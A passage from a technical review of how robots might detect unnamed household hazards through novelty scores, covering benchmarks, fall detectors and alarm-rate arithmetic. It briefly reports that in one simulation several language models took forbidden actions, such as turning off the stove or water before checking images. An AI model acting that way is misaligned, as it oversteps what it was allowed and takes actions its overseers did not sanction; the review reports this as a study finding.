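The group counted all the harmless anomalies as positives, so the detector gained credit for flagging them. The negatives were ordinary tunnels, factory space and tidy corridors. Because anomalies appeared in 40 to 53% of the test frames, the proportions also don't show how often a working robot would raise a needless alarm.

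The frame counts can make the tests look larger than they were, too. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, so if the group kept every frame, the 365 frames of tape amount to about 12 seconds of video and the 284 frames of hanging cable to less than 10. The hazards were also dangers to the robot or its mission, such as a wet ceiling that can drip on a drone. A home robot's specification exists largely to protect people, and none of these tests measured danger to them.

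### Later tests on mobile robots

Mantegazza's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection*, describes a much larger collection. A small wheeled robot made more than 550 runs through six university corridors at different times of day, sometimes with the furniture rearranged, so the examples of normal conditions vary more realistically. The latest release has 20 kinds of anomaly, including boxes, open doors, sawdust and glass shards.

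In the short runs, the operator drove the robot towards the anomaly from two metres away and kept it in view until the robot was five centimetres from it. This makes detection easier than when a robot glimpses something at the edge of the picture. About 65% of the 129,846 test frames are anomalous, but only 359 show shards, screws or water. If a detector went from ranking those 359 frames above all normal frames to ranking them below all normal frames, the pooled AUROC would drop by only 0.004.

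Mantegazza compared several detectors on an earlier release with 16 kinds of anomaly. Those trained only on normal frames had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73. Adding known anomalies to the training raised the best detector's AUROC to 0.80, but most of the gain was on the kinds of anomaly it had been trained on. If the test hadn't held out whole kinds, all of that gain would have looked like better detection of unexpected anomalies.

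The thesis also includes a demonstration in a home, because pandemic restrictions kept the robot indoors. When the detector raised an alarm, the robot stopped, flashed its lights and took control away from the person driving it. Mantegazza reports that it always stopped at a safe distance from the anomalies, which were household items such as a pillow, a bottle and a mug. The demonstration showed that the robot could detect new objects, but most of its alarms were false alarms for hazard detection because such objects are ordinarily harmless.

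Wozniak and Krzeszowski (2026), in *Patch Memory Bank k-NN for Semi-supervised Visual Hazard Detection*, used nearest-neighbour distances instead of an autoencoder. Their method finds the normal training images most similar to a new image, scores each patch of the new image by its distance from the nearest patches in those images, and uses the highest patch score as the image's score. They tested it with features from four pretrained networks.

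The researchers used an image generator to create the test hazards. They started with a mobile robot's photographs of indoor spaces and had the generator add cables, a bin, a box, a trolley, a puddle, a person or sharp shards, or set fire to something already in the scene. They checked every result by hand, and the complete test set has 2,669 images. This method avoids the danger of staging real hazards such as fire, but the generator may leave traces in the images that a detector could respond to. Wozniak and Krzeszowski found that the edited images were on average only about 2.5% further from the training images than the originals were. But a small average difference doesn't rule out traces that the detector can use, especially when the hazards occupy only part of the image. A better control would be to have the generator add a harmless object, such as a vase, to some of the photographs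 and use those as negatives.

DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, had the best pooled AUROC on both test recordings, at 0.79 and 0.81. Its results for single hazards were uneven, and an older network called VGG-16 did much better on fire:

| Hazard | DINOv2, recordings 1 and 3 | VGG-16, recordings 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.87, 0.83 |
| Box | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.76, 0.69 |
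| Shards | 0.80, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Liquid | 0.59, 0.66 | 0.72, 0.68 |
| Fire | 0.59, 0.59 | 0.82, 0.76 |
| All eight kinds | 0.79, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.73 |

Someone choosing a network by the bottom row would pick DINOv2. The robot would then be good at noticing people and boxes, which are usually the least surprising things in a home, but poor at noticing fire.

The normal photographs in this test include changes in lighting, layout and human activity, and some of these caused false alarms. Wozniak and Krzeszowski acknowledge that their method treats every large deviation as a potential hazard, even when the change is harmless. Neither their test nor Mantegazza's compared hazards with a set of harmless new objects, so neither reports the AUROC that a home robot's builder most needs.

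### Hazards outside the label set on the road

Road research has come closer to such a test. *COOOL*, the "Challenge of Out-of-Label" (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), presents more than 200 dashcam videos for evaluation only. Annotators drew boxes around hazards and around nuisance objects that were not hazards. The hazards include kangaroos, wild boars, smoke and plastic bags, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians. Competitors received the videos and boxes and had to work out when the driver reacted, which boxed objects were hazards, and what to call them.

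The scoring rule for identifying hazards discourages competitors from flagging everything. It divides the number of correctly flagged objects by the number of true hazards or the number of flagged objects, whichever is larger. With one true hazard in view, a system scores 1 for flagging only that object and 0.25 for flagging it along with three harmless ones.

Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024), in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, came second out of 32 teams with a rule that amounts to novelty detection. They ran an ordinary image classifier on every boxed object and called it a hazard unless its class belonged to a short list of normal traffic. Their scores on the competition's hidden portion show what each step added:

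| Rule for choosing hazards | Score |
|---|---|
| The object nearest the centre of the picture | 0.221 |
| Every boxed object | 0.355 |
| Every object except cars | 0.474 |
| Every object outside the normal-traffic list | 0.535 |
| The same, without objects that barely move | 0.570 |

This is evidence for the proposal. Among objects that people had judged worth boxing, leaving out the familiar ones raised the score from 0.355 to 0.535. But the organisers chose the videos to show rare and unusual hazards, so they built much of the link between novelty and danger into the collection. Hazards also made up about 36% of the boxed objects on average, a far higher share than on an ordinary drive. Under the scoring rule, that share equals the score for flagging every object, 0.355.

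Picek and colleagues added "tank" and "cloud" to the list of normal traffic because the classifier often gave those labels to small, distant vehicles, especially at night. The detector might therefore miss smoke, one of the benchmark's hazards, if the classifier labelled it a cloud. People were not on the list, so the rule flagged every correctly recognised pedestrian as a hazard, including those on the pavement.

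They had no labelled examples to develop with, so they compared versions on the competition's public leaderboard. The traffic list scored 0.799 there and 0.535 on the hidden portion. The hidden videos were probably harder, since the untuned rule of flagging every object fell by a similar amount, from 0.618 to 0.355, which overtuning can't explain.

The winning entry, described in *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos* (2025), chose hazards by combining several hand-written rules. It used anomaly detection for a different task, identifying when the driver had reacted based on changes in speed and sound. It scored 0.573 overall across the three tasks, compared with 0.518 for Picek and colleagues.

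Every COOOL video contains at least one hazard, so no competitor had to recognise an uneventful drive. For the next competition, *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) combined COOOL with two other dashcam collections, making about 700 videos, and labelled each clip as showing a hazard, an accident or no incident. Systems have to write a short report of what went wrong, or no report if there was no incident. This penalises false alarms on ordinary driving, but most of what appears on an ordinary drive is familiar. To test for false alarms on harmless novelty, the collection would also need clips of something strange that endangers nobody, such as a carnival float passing on the other side of the road.

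## Hazards that look familiar

Most of the hazards in those tests put something unusual in front of the camera, such as shards on a floor or a kangaroo on a road, but many household dangers look ordinary. A novelty score depends only on the detector's input, so a dangerous scene and a harmless one that produce the same input get the same score. If the dangerous scene resembles much of the reference set, a more accurate model of that set will only lower the scene's score. Hazards like these cap recall unless the builder lowers the threshold so far that ordinary activity triggers alarms.

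### Dangers that a frame doesn't show

A tea towel on a lit hob is dangerous because of how two ordinary objects are arranged. A detector that scores each object separately can't react to the arrangement, however well it scores single objects.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HomeGuard*, give the example of an instruction to heat food in the microwave, which is dangerous only if the container is metal. They edited real indoor photographs to make 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones. Each safe scene keeps the instruction from an unsafe scene but changes whatever made that scene dangerous. Pairs like these would also suit a test of novelty detectors. Because both pictures in a pair are edited, traces of editing are less likely to reveal which one is hazardous than in Wozniak and Krzeszowski's test, where only the hazardous pictures were edited.

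With a pan left on the hob, the danger comes from elapsed time. ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HomeLoop*, simulate homes in which hazards develop while a robot decides what to do. Their pan heats up according to a standard formula, with *t* in seconds:

`T(t) = T_end − (T_end − T_start) × exp(−t / 250)`

*T_end* is the temperature at which the contents would eventually settle. In one task the pan ignites 170 seconds after the smoke alarm sounds. In that time the temperature of the contents closes about half of the remaining gap to *T_end*, since 1 − exp(−170/250) is 0.49. Between two camera frames a tenth of a second apart, it closes about 0.04% of the gap. A detector that scores single frames, or compares each frame with the one before, therefore has almost no change to detect until smoke appears. Smoke is ambiguous too, because ordinary frying often sets off alarms in real kitchens,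 and ElMallah and colleagues set their simulated alarm to do the same.

Other dangerous properties are invisible in a colour image. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) filled two identical bottles with water, one at about 60 °C and the other at about 20 °C, and an ordinary camera could not distinguish them. Similarly, if photographs of hot and cold plates follow the same distribution, any score computed from them separates the two with an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A more broadly trained network could recover some of the difference between dogs and cats from Li and colleagues' photographs, but it could not do the same for the plates because their photographs contain no information about temperature.

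A thermal camera does separate the bottles, although Yu and colleagues note that it fails when an object and its background look equally warm. It also can't identify bleach poured into a lemonade bottle, because both liquids are at room temperature. If the household eats hot food every evening, four weeks of thermal images will be full of hot plates, so the detector will score the next one as normal even though the camera registers its heat. The thermal camera would be more useful for applying a written rule about touching or handing over anything above a certain temperature.

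Finally, the robot itself may be about to create the danger. An oil bottle standing on an unlit hob is harmless until the robot lights the burner. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes this scene among 161 simulated household tasks with 388 risks. The robot has to act before the risky step for 24.2% of the risks, for example by moving the bottle, and after it for the other 75.8%, for example by turning the burner off. The researchers designed these tasks, so the shares may not match real homes. With either kind of risk, the camera can show an ordinary kitchen when the robot chooses its action.

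The builder could use a second model to predict what the camera will show after the action, then score that image for novelty. For the oil bottle, the image would show a bottle on a lit burner. A detector that scores single objects would still pass it as familiar, just as it passed the towel. The danger can also depend on the robot's route. Mantegazza and colleagues point out that puddles are dangerous only if they lie in the robot's path.

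### When the reference set contains the hazard

A hazard can also look familiar because the detector learned from it, like the swollen battery that lay on the worktop throughout the recording. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, describe contaminated data as a mixture, in which a share *η* of the observations are undetected anomalies:

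`p(x) = (1 − η) × p_normal(x) + η × p_anomaly(x)`

Suppose a family often leaves a pan with its handle sticking out over the edge of the hob, where a child could pull it down. This scene makes up 5% of the recording and always looks much the same. The other 95% is spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of ordinary scene, so each makes up 0.095%. The dangerous scene is about 53 times as common as any ordinary one, and a density score ranks it as the least novel. Even if it made up only 0.1% of the recording, it would be about as familiar as the ordinary scenes. A score based on the single nearest neighbour would rate it as familiar if the recording contained just one such frame.

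One defence is to tighten the boundary of what counts as normal, so that the rarest reference observations fall outside it. Ruff and colleagues say this generally makes a detector more robust to contamination but often causes more false alarms. It works on one-off accidents, such as a glass that broke during the recording, but not on dangerous habits, which recur throughout the recordings. Adding recordings from other homes helps only if those families don't share the habit, and some hazards, such as trailing cables, are common to many homes.

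### Scoring relations, sequences and context

Some of these misses happen because the detector scores too small a piece of the scene, so an obvious remedy is to score a larger piece. Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation in a region where normal data are improbable, which is close to "novelty" as used here. They distinguish three types of anomaly.

A point anomaly is a single observation that is improbable by itself, so *p(x)* is low. A swollen battery is an example, if the swelling is visible. A contextual anomaly is improbable in its circumstances *c*, so *p(x | c)* is low even though *p(x)* may be high. A lit hob at three in the morning is an example. A collective anomaly is a set of related observations that are improbable together, so *p(x₁, …, xₙ)* is low even if every *p(xᵢ)* is high. Examples are a towel on a lit hob and an hour of frames in which a pan is on the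 heat and nobody comes in.

A detector needs a lot of data to use context, though. Suppose the hob is on for two hours a day and never at 3 a.m. Over four weeks it is lit in 8% of the frames, so a lit hob looks normal unless the detector takes the time into account. But four weeks include only 28 nights. Even if the hob is off at 3 a.m. on all of them, the probability of it being on at that time could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence and assuming the nights are independent. If the detector also takes the day of the week into account, it has only four nights for each day, and the upper limit rises to 53%.

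Flagging new relations between objects would also cause many false alarms. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 kinds of object. If 1,500 of them appeared side by side during the recording, each of the other 3,450 would raise an alarm the first time it appeared, and very few would be as dangerous as a towel next to a flame. The detector also needs context to judge sequences, since an hour on the heat is normal for soup but dangerous for oil.

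*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could find anomalies in smart-home data. Some samples were snapshots of 62 devices, for example with the heating and air conditioning both on. Others were timed sequences of 20 to 4,732 device events, which might include a tap left running. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, was 66.1% accurate on the snapshots and 57.8% accurate on the sequences. ElMallah and colleagues add that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model by a measure that combines precision and recall, flagged 78% of the normal logs. They suggest that a device log alone doesn't contain enough information to diagnose the state of a home.

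Their own simulation lets newer models check a house camera or send the robot to look. Even so, more than twice as many attempts failed because the model did something forbidden as because it missed a necessary step. Several models turned off the stove or the water before looking at any images. All these models judged the home from general knowledge, so the results don't measure how well a novelty score would do with the same sequences. They do show that many false alarms can remain after adding time and context.

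### SafetyDetect

An earlier dataset tested relations more directly. For *Don't forget to put the milk back!*, Mullen, Goyal and colleagues (2024) built SafetyDetect, which contains 1,000 simulated home scenes with up to five problems in each. The problems belong to 13 classes, including spills, lit stoves, sharp objects within a child's reach and food left out of the fridge. The researchers use "anomalies" to mean unsafe or unsanitary conditions, however common.

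Their method starts from a scene graph, in which objects are nodes and relations such as "on" and "inside" are links. A program turns the graph into short phrases giving each object's room and what it is resting on, such as medication in the living room on the floor. GPT-4 then sorts each phrase into one of four categories: normal, unsafe, unsanitary or unsafe for children. The researchers also tried simpler inputs and a version that asked for anomalies directly, without the categories:

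| Input to the language model | Four categories? | Anomalies found |
|---|---|---|
| List of objects, with examples | yes | 12.4% |
| Description of the scene, with examples | yes | 21.5% |
| Relations | no | 18.8% |
| Relations, with examples | no | 38.8% |
| Relations | yes | 83.2% |
| Relations, with examples | yes | 94.0% |
| Relations, with examples that explain the reasoning | yes | 96.0% |

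Replacing the list of objects with relations between them raised detection from 12.4% to 94.0%. But detection was only 38.8% when the model was given relations and examples and had to pick out anomalies without the four categories. The best results needed both the arrangement of the objects and an explicit question about danger.

SafetyDetect offers little support for novelty scores because its method has no reference set. Mullen and colleagues say they avoided one because it is hard to record a home with nothing wrong in it, and because many changes to a home are harmless.

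The 96% also depends on the perfect scene graph that the simulator supplied. The researchers say they noticed few false alarms, but they could not measure a reliable rate because the simulated scenes already contained many odd relations. Detection fell to 89.1% in 20 trials with a real robot in a single room with few objects (an April 2024 version of the paper gives 82.7%). The software that built the graph often failed to detect spills. The phrases can also omit the hazard, since a box on the living-room floor sounds normal even if it is blocking the doorway. They don't record how long an object has been there either, so the method can't distinguish a pan that someone has just put on the stove from one they forgot an hour ago.

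### Surprise inside a robot's controller

A detector could also look for novelty inside the network that controls the robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Beyond Behaviour* (Vo and Phung, 2026) tested whether the internal states of three VLAs, VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA, change when a robot causes harm in a home.

They used 1,506 generated videos. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 1,200 of them for *ROBOSHACKLES* by taking opening frames from real robot recordings, editing in a hazard, and having a video generator continue the scene. These 1,200 videos cover six kinds of harm, including fires, falling objects and injuries to a person's hand. Some of the harms follow from harmless-sounding instructions, such as turning on a tap when the sink is already full. The other 306 videos came from *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which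 tests whether models can recognise unsafe actions.

Vo and Phung gave each model one frame at a time with the instruction "complete the household task". At each layer they studied, they recorded the model's internal numbers *H* and calculated how fast these had changed since the previous sampled frame, about a tenth of a second earlier:

`δ = (H_now − H_before) / (t_now − t_before)`

They then compared this change with the changes between "calm" frames, in which no harm was visible yet. For each internal number *j*, they took the mean *μ_j* and variance *σ_j²* of the calm changes. Leaving out a small constant that keeps the divisor from reaching zero, the transition surprise is:

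`Q = √( Σ_j (δ_j − μ_j)² / σ_j² )`

Suppose a model has two internal numbers whose calm changes average 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. If the numbers change by 3 and 4, *Q* is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2. *Q* is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores how the numbers vary together, and it applies to changes instead of single images. It is therefore a novelty score for very short sequences, with the calm changes as its reference set. Each video was scored against calm changes from other videos only.

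In the parts of the models that process images and language, transition surprise rose as the harm approached and peaked when it became visible. This happened in both collections and in both tested versions of each model. The part that generates movements reacted less.

However, calm frames come from early in a video, and later frames differ from them for reasons other than danger. Generated videos drift from their starting image, and things move most when a mug falls or a fire starts. When Vo and Phung compared frames only with calm frames from the same second of a video, the rise in surprise before impact disappeared in the HomeSafe-Bench videos, though the peak at impact remained. In the RoboShackles videos the earlier rise remained, but object motion rose in the same way. Matching frames by object motion and change in appearance cut the difference in surprise near the harm to about a third.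 The clearest exception was GR00T N1.7, whose language layers stayed unusual after the harm began even when the researchers matched frames by time, visual change and type of danger.

Even the uncorrected peak would come too late for most purposes, because by then the mug has hit the floor. Part of the reason is that the calm frames in the reference set may contain hazards as long as no harm is visible, so a pan overheating on the hob can count as normal.

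The researchers also measured where each model would move the robot's gripper. They rebuilt the positions of the gripper and the harm in a simulator, then divided how much closer the gripper got to the harm by how far it moved. The result is 1 for a movement straight towards the harm and −1 for one straight away from it. On the RoboShackles videos, all three models mostly moved the gripper towards the harm. On the HomeSafe-Bench videos, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA did the same, while X-VLA moved it towards the harm, away from it and sideways about equally often.

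Vo and Phung caution that an unusual internal state doesn't establish that a model has recognised danger. They didn't measure movements in calm frames, so they can't tell whether visible harm changed what the robot did. The robot may have just kept reaching for the object in its task, which is often where the harm occurs in these videos. The movement results cover only scenes whose geometry they could reconstruct without adjustment (815 of 2,157 RoboShackles frames and 166 of 399 from HomeSafe-Bench). That restriction excluded most of the RoboShackles frames in which the robot threatens a person whose whole body is in view.

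## Calculating alarm rates and setting the threshold

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of checked observations that contain a hazard. Hazards are probably thousands of times rarer in an ordinary kitchen than anomalies were in Mantegazza and colleagues' test frames, so a detector that looks good in testing can, in a kitchen, raise alarms that are nearly always false.

### From rates to alarms per day

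Let *H* mean that an observation contains a hazard and *A* that the detector raises an alarm. Precision is P(*H* | *A*), the probability of a hazard given an alarm, and Bayes' rule gives it as:

`P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) / P(A)`

P(*A* | *H*) is the recall *r*, and P(*H*) is the base rate *b*. An alarm can occur because the detector catches a hazard, which has probability *r* × *b*. It can also occur when there is no hazard, which has probability *f* × (1 − *b*), where *f* is the false-alarm rate. P(*A*) is the sum of the two, so:

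`precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))`

Suppose a robot checks a kitchen once a minute for eight hours a day. That is 480 checks a day and 14,400 in 30 days. Suppose also that exactly one of those checks contains an unnamed hazard, and that the detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate.

The other 14,399 checks produce about 720 false alarms, or 24 a day. The single hazard produces 0.9 real alarms on average. Precision is therefore 0.9 / 720.9, or about 0.12%, so about one alarm in 800 is real.

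Better recall would hardly help. If the detector caught every hazard, one alarm in 721 would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate has much more effect:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Precision at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 a day | 0.12% |
| 1% | 4.8 a day | 0.6% |
| 0.21% | 1 a day | 3% |
| 0.006% | 1 in 33 days | 50% |

To get one false alarm a day, the builder needs a false alarm rate of 1/480, or 0.21%. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms have to match real ones at 0.9 in 30 days. That requires a rate of 0.9 / 14,399, or about 0.006%, which is 1/800 of the original 5%.

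The base rate here is a guess, and the share of alarms that are real depends on it. If hazards were ten times as common, about one alarm in 81 would be real at the original 5%.

### The ceiling for a perfect novelty detector

Now suppose the builder has a perfect novelty detector, which raises an alarm for everything new and for nothing else. Writing *N* for "new", its performance depends only on how novelty and danger overlap in the home:

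`recall = P(N | H)`

`precision = P(H | N)`

Recall is the share of hazards that look new, and precision is the share of new things that are hazardous. Suppose 300 harmless new things and one hazard appear in the kitchen each month, and half of all hazards look new. On average, the detector catches 0.5 hazards a month and raises 300 false alarms. Its recall is 50% and its precision is 0.5 / 300.5, or about 0.17%.

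Even a detector that never mistook anything familiar for something new would give the household ten false alarms a day, all from harmless new things. A better network can't reduce them. Enlarging the reference set would, but it could also make hazards look familiar. If half of hazards look new, half of the alarms would be real only if a harmless new thing appeared just once every two months, and a single bag of shopping could contain more than one.

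The detector would have to flag familiar things to catch the other half of the hazards, but nearly all of the 14,400 checks show only familiar things.

There seem to be no published measurements of these two shares for homes. Measuring them would take a lot of work, because someone would have to review long recordings and notice hazards that nobody had listed. If each home had one such hazard a month, finding 30 would take about 30 months of recordings from one home, or one month from 30 homes.

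Indukuri and colleagues built an image collection that at least has the right categories. Of its 284 hazardous images, 173 are also anomalous, and 113 other images are anomalous but harmless. A perfect anomaly detector would have a recall of 61% and a precision of 60% on this collection. But the team generated the images artificially, drew on sources that include construction sites and natural disasters, and put more than 100 images in each class. The 60% precision reflects those choices and can't be used to estimate the share of new things in a kitchen that are dangerous.

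### What fall detectors have measured

Falls are a named hazard, so researchers can count them, and their results show how strongly the base rate affects precision. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, monitored seven residents of a care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. A depth camera on the ceiling tracked each resident's posture, and two researchers watched all the video and found 74 real falls in 6,272 hours.

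The team updated the software after the first four residents and tested it on the other three. It detected 23 of their 34 falls, a recall of 68%, and its precision was 42%. These numbers imply 32 false alarms in 145 days of recording, or about one every four or five days.

A precision of 42% is far higher than any in the kitchen example, but these residents fell about once every four days. With the same recall and the same number of false alarms per day, the camera's precision would be about 9% for someone who fell once every 30 days and under 1% for someone who fell once a year.

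Other fall detectors show a similar pattern. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports on worn sensors that recorded nine care-home residents for 214 hours. The system caught the only fall and raised 10 false alarms, so one alarm in 11 was real. It had raised no false alarms in 28.6 hours with five young adults. This is weak evidence that the false alarm rate is lower for young adults, because at the care-home rate we would expect 1.3 false alarms in that time, with about a one-in-four chance of none.

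*Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* describes a detector with an average AUROC of 0.992 for three people who carried a phone at home for two to seven days and did not fall. With the threshold set for 90% recall, it raised 1.0, 1.1 and 4.6 false alarms a day for the three participants.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Low precision may still be acceptable if a missed hazard is much worse than a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whichever decision has the lowest expected cost given the evidence. For an observation *x*, the detector should raise an alarm when the expected cost of staying silent is higher than that of an alarm:

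`P(H | x) × C_miss > P(no H | x) × C_false`

*C_miss* is the cost of missing a hazard and *C_false* is the cost of a false alarm. Applying Bayes' rule to both probabilities and rearranging gives:

`p(x | H) / p(x | no H) > ((1 − b) / b) × (C_false / C_miss)`

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is with a hazard present as without one. The right side is the odds against a hazard multiplied by the ratio of the harm from a false alarm to the harm from a miss. In the kitchen example, the odds against a hazard are 14,399 to 1.

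If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 144 to justify an alarm. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the ratio only has to exceed 1.44. If a false alarm takes up one minute of someone's time, a miss that is 100 times as bad is equivalent to losing less than two hours, and one that is 10,000 times as bad is equivalent to losing about a week.

For a detector that outputs only "alarm" or "no alarm", the likelihood ratio of an alarm is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. The example detector's ratio is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. This is below 144 and above 1.44, so whether anyone should respond to its alarms depends on the cost of a miss. The table gives the average cost over 30 days, counting each false alarm as 1:

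| Cost of a miss | Respond to every alarm | Ignore every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 730 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,720 | 10,000 |

The two policies do about the same expected harm when a miss is 800 times as bad as a false alarm. Failing to flag a house fire is worse than that by any reasonable estimate, but failing to flag a hazard that breaks a mug probably isn't. An unnamed hazard could lead to either, and the builder has to decide how bad a miss is before knowing which.

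A novelty score also isn't a likelihood ratio. To convert a score into a ratio, the tester has to compare how often hazards and harmless observations get that score, using hazards that the builder didn't think of. A high score may not correspond to a high ratio, as in the factory test where mist scored above tape.

### The best case for frequent false alarms

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same rule that justified turning the tunnel drone back to explain why the body's defences so often respond when there is no threat. If fleeing uses 100 calories, failing to flee from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories, and fleeing gives complete protection, an animal should flee from any noise that has more than a 1% chance of coming from a lion.

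Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms and that this is normal. Strictly, the 99% applies to noises at the threshold. Louder or closer noises are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms would be lower. The argument is still sound, and it is the best defence of a household detector whose alarms are false 799 times in 800. If a swollen battery could burn the house down, catching it may justify 800 brief interruptions.

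The principle applies only when a response causes little disruption and a missed danger would do serious harm. Even two-minute responses take up 48 minutes a day if there are 24 of them. Each false alarm may also do more harm as the number of alarms rises, because people can become slower to respond to the next one. A robot that stops while pouring boiling water could also create a hazard.

Nesse's rule also assumes that the response works. If responding prevents only half of the harm on average, the likelihood ratio has to be about twice as high to justify an alarm.

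*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms under a less favourable trade-off, using two VLAs doing simulated tasks where every failure was a timeout. On an alarm, the robot would stop, reset and try again. The study set the penalty for a reset at ten times the penalty for running a typical successful attempt. Stopping a failing attempt at its first step then saved less than a quarter of the reset penalty, while stopping an attempt that would have succeeded added more than the full reset penalty.

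On the two main test sets, 11% and 14% of attempts failed, so failures were far more common than hazards in the kitchen example. Even so, an ideal detector that caught every failure immediately would do more harm than good if its false-alarm rate exceeded a break-even value of 2.0 to 3.3%. One real monitor raised an alarm when the robot's arm had barely moved for some time. It missed some failures and caught others late, which lowered its break-even value to 1.01%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

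The researchers also tried choosing thresholds that minimised cost. For five of the eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new data. Having the robot back off and resume the task, a less disruptive response, cut the extra cost of the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. But on the main test sets, the researchers found no clear evidence that any real monitor was better than never intervening.

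These failures wasted time but hurt nobody, and the study used assumed losses rather than measured ones. Preventing a household fire would justify far more false alarms. The study still gives a reason to test the alarm and the response together, since the same alarm can be useful with one response and harmful with another.

### A high AUROC with frequent warnings

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, June 2026) shows how a detector can rank observations very well and still interrupt the robot often. Mahato and Ren looked for signs of coming failure inside OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA. They ran it 100 times in each condition, on five simulated tasks. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%.

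They then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to recognise the steps just before a failure. On failed attempts with the rectangle, the best version separated the 15 steps before failure from the other steps with an AUROC of 0.972.

For the warning test, Mahato and Ren used runs with unaltered images and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. A warning began after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and no new warning could begin for the next five steps. The best classifier averaged 3.32 warnings per attempt, although warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps.

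The 3.32 isn't a reliable estimate of the false alarms new runs would produce, because the researchers counted warnings on the same runs they used to set the threshold. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of its 100 attempts in the main test with unaltered images. And the robot paused during each warning, which may have changed what happened next.

The AUROC probably overstates the classifier's performance too, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Their classifier also learned from examples of failure, whereas a detector of unnamed hazards has no examples of what it is meant to find.

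Even a genuine AUROC of 0.972 would not imply many correct alarms, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. Suppose the kitchen detector had that AUROC, and its scores for harmless and hazardous checks followed two bell curves of equal width. The builder could set the threshold in several ways:

| Aim when setting the threshold | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% of hazards | 90% | 37 a day | 0.08% |
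| Lowest cost if a miss costs 10,000 | 89% | 33 a day | 0.09% |
| One false alarm a day | 44% | 1 a day | 1.4% |
| Lowest cost if a miss costs 100 | 31% | 1 in 3 days | 3% |
| Half of alarms real | 3% | 1 in 3 years | 50% |

The earlier table lowered the false-alarm rate while holding recall at 90%, which only a better detector could do. Raising the threshold on an existing detector reduces both false alarms and recall. At the threshold where half of its alarms are real, this detector misses 97% of hazards. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, and the last row is especially sensitive to their shape because it depends on scores far out in the tail. The builder therefore has to measure recall at the false-alarm rate the household will tolerate, since AUROC doesn't provide it.

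### Counting alarm episodes

All these calculations treat checks as independent, but neighbouring checks rarely are. A new lamp that scores above the threshold at 9:00 will probably do so again at 9:01. If it stays above the threshold for ten minutes and nothing else exceeds it all day, the false-alarm rate is 10 / 480, or 2.1%. Ten unrelated objects that each exceed the threshold once, at different times, would give the same rate, but the household would experience ten separate interruptions instead of one long alarm.

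The tester should therefore group consecutive alarms into episodes. An episode can begin when the score passes the threshold and end when the score has stayed below the threshold for a fixed time, such as five minutes. If the 24 false alarms a day in the kitchen example came in runs of six, they would form four episodes a day. Precision per episode would be 0.9 / 120.9, or about 0.7%, instead of 0.12%.

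Grouping matters even more for video. At 30 frames a second, eight hours contain 864,000 frames, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would result in 864 flagged frames. These could come from a single object in view for about half a minute, or from hundreds of brief flickers. Requiring several flagged frames in a row removes many of the flickers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold. The paper sets that threshold by the share of successful episodes with a false alarm, not by the share of frames.

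Repeated checks of the same hazard are also not independent, which is another reason to measure recall by encounter. A swollen battery that lies on the worktop for three days appears in 1,440 checks. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching it, the detector would almost certainly succeed. But the battery looks much the same every time, so a detector that misses it at first may keep missing it.

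Continuous monitoring has no natural number of harmless events from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. Kamo and colleagues did not calculate one because nobody can count how many times a resident did not fall. Counting false alarms per day avoids this problem and is easier for a household to understand.

Low false-alarm rates take a long time to verify. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* independent checks, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.21% therefore takes about 1,440 checks without a false alarm, or three days, and showing that it is below 0.006% takes about 48,000, or 100 days, and longer if neighbouring checks are correlated.

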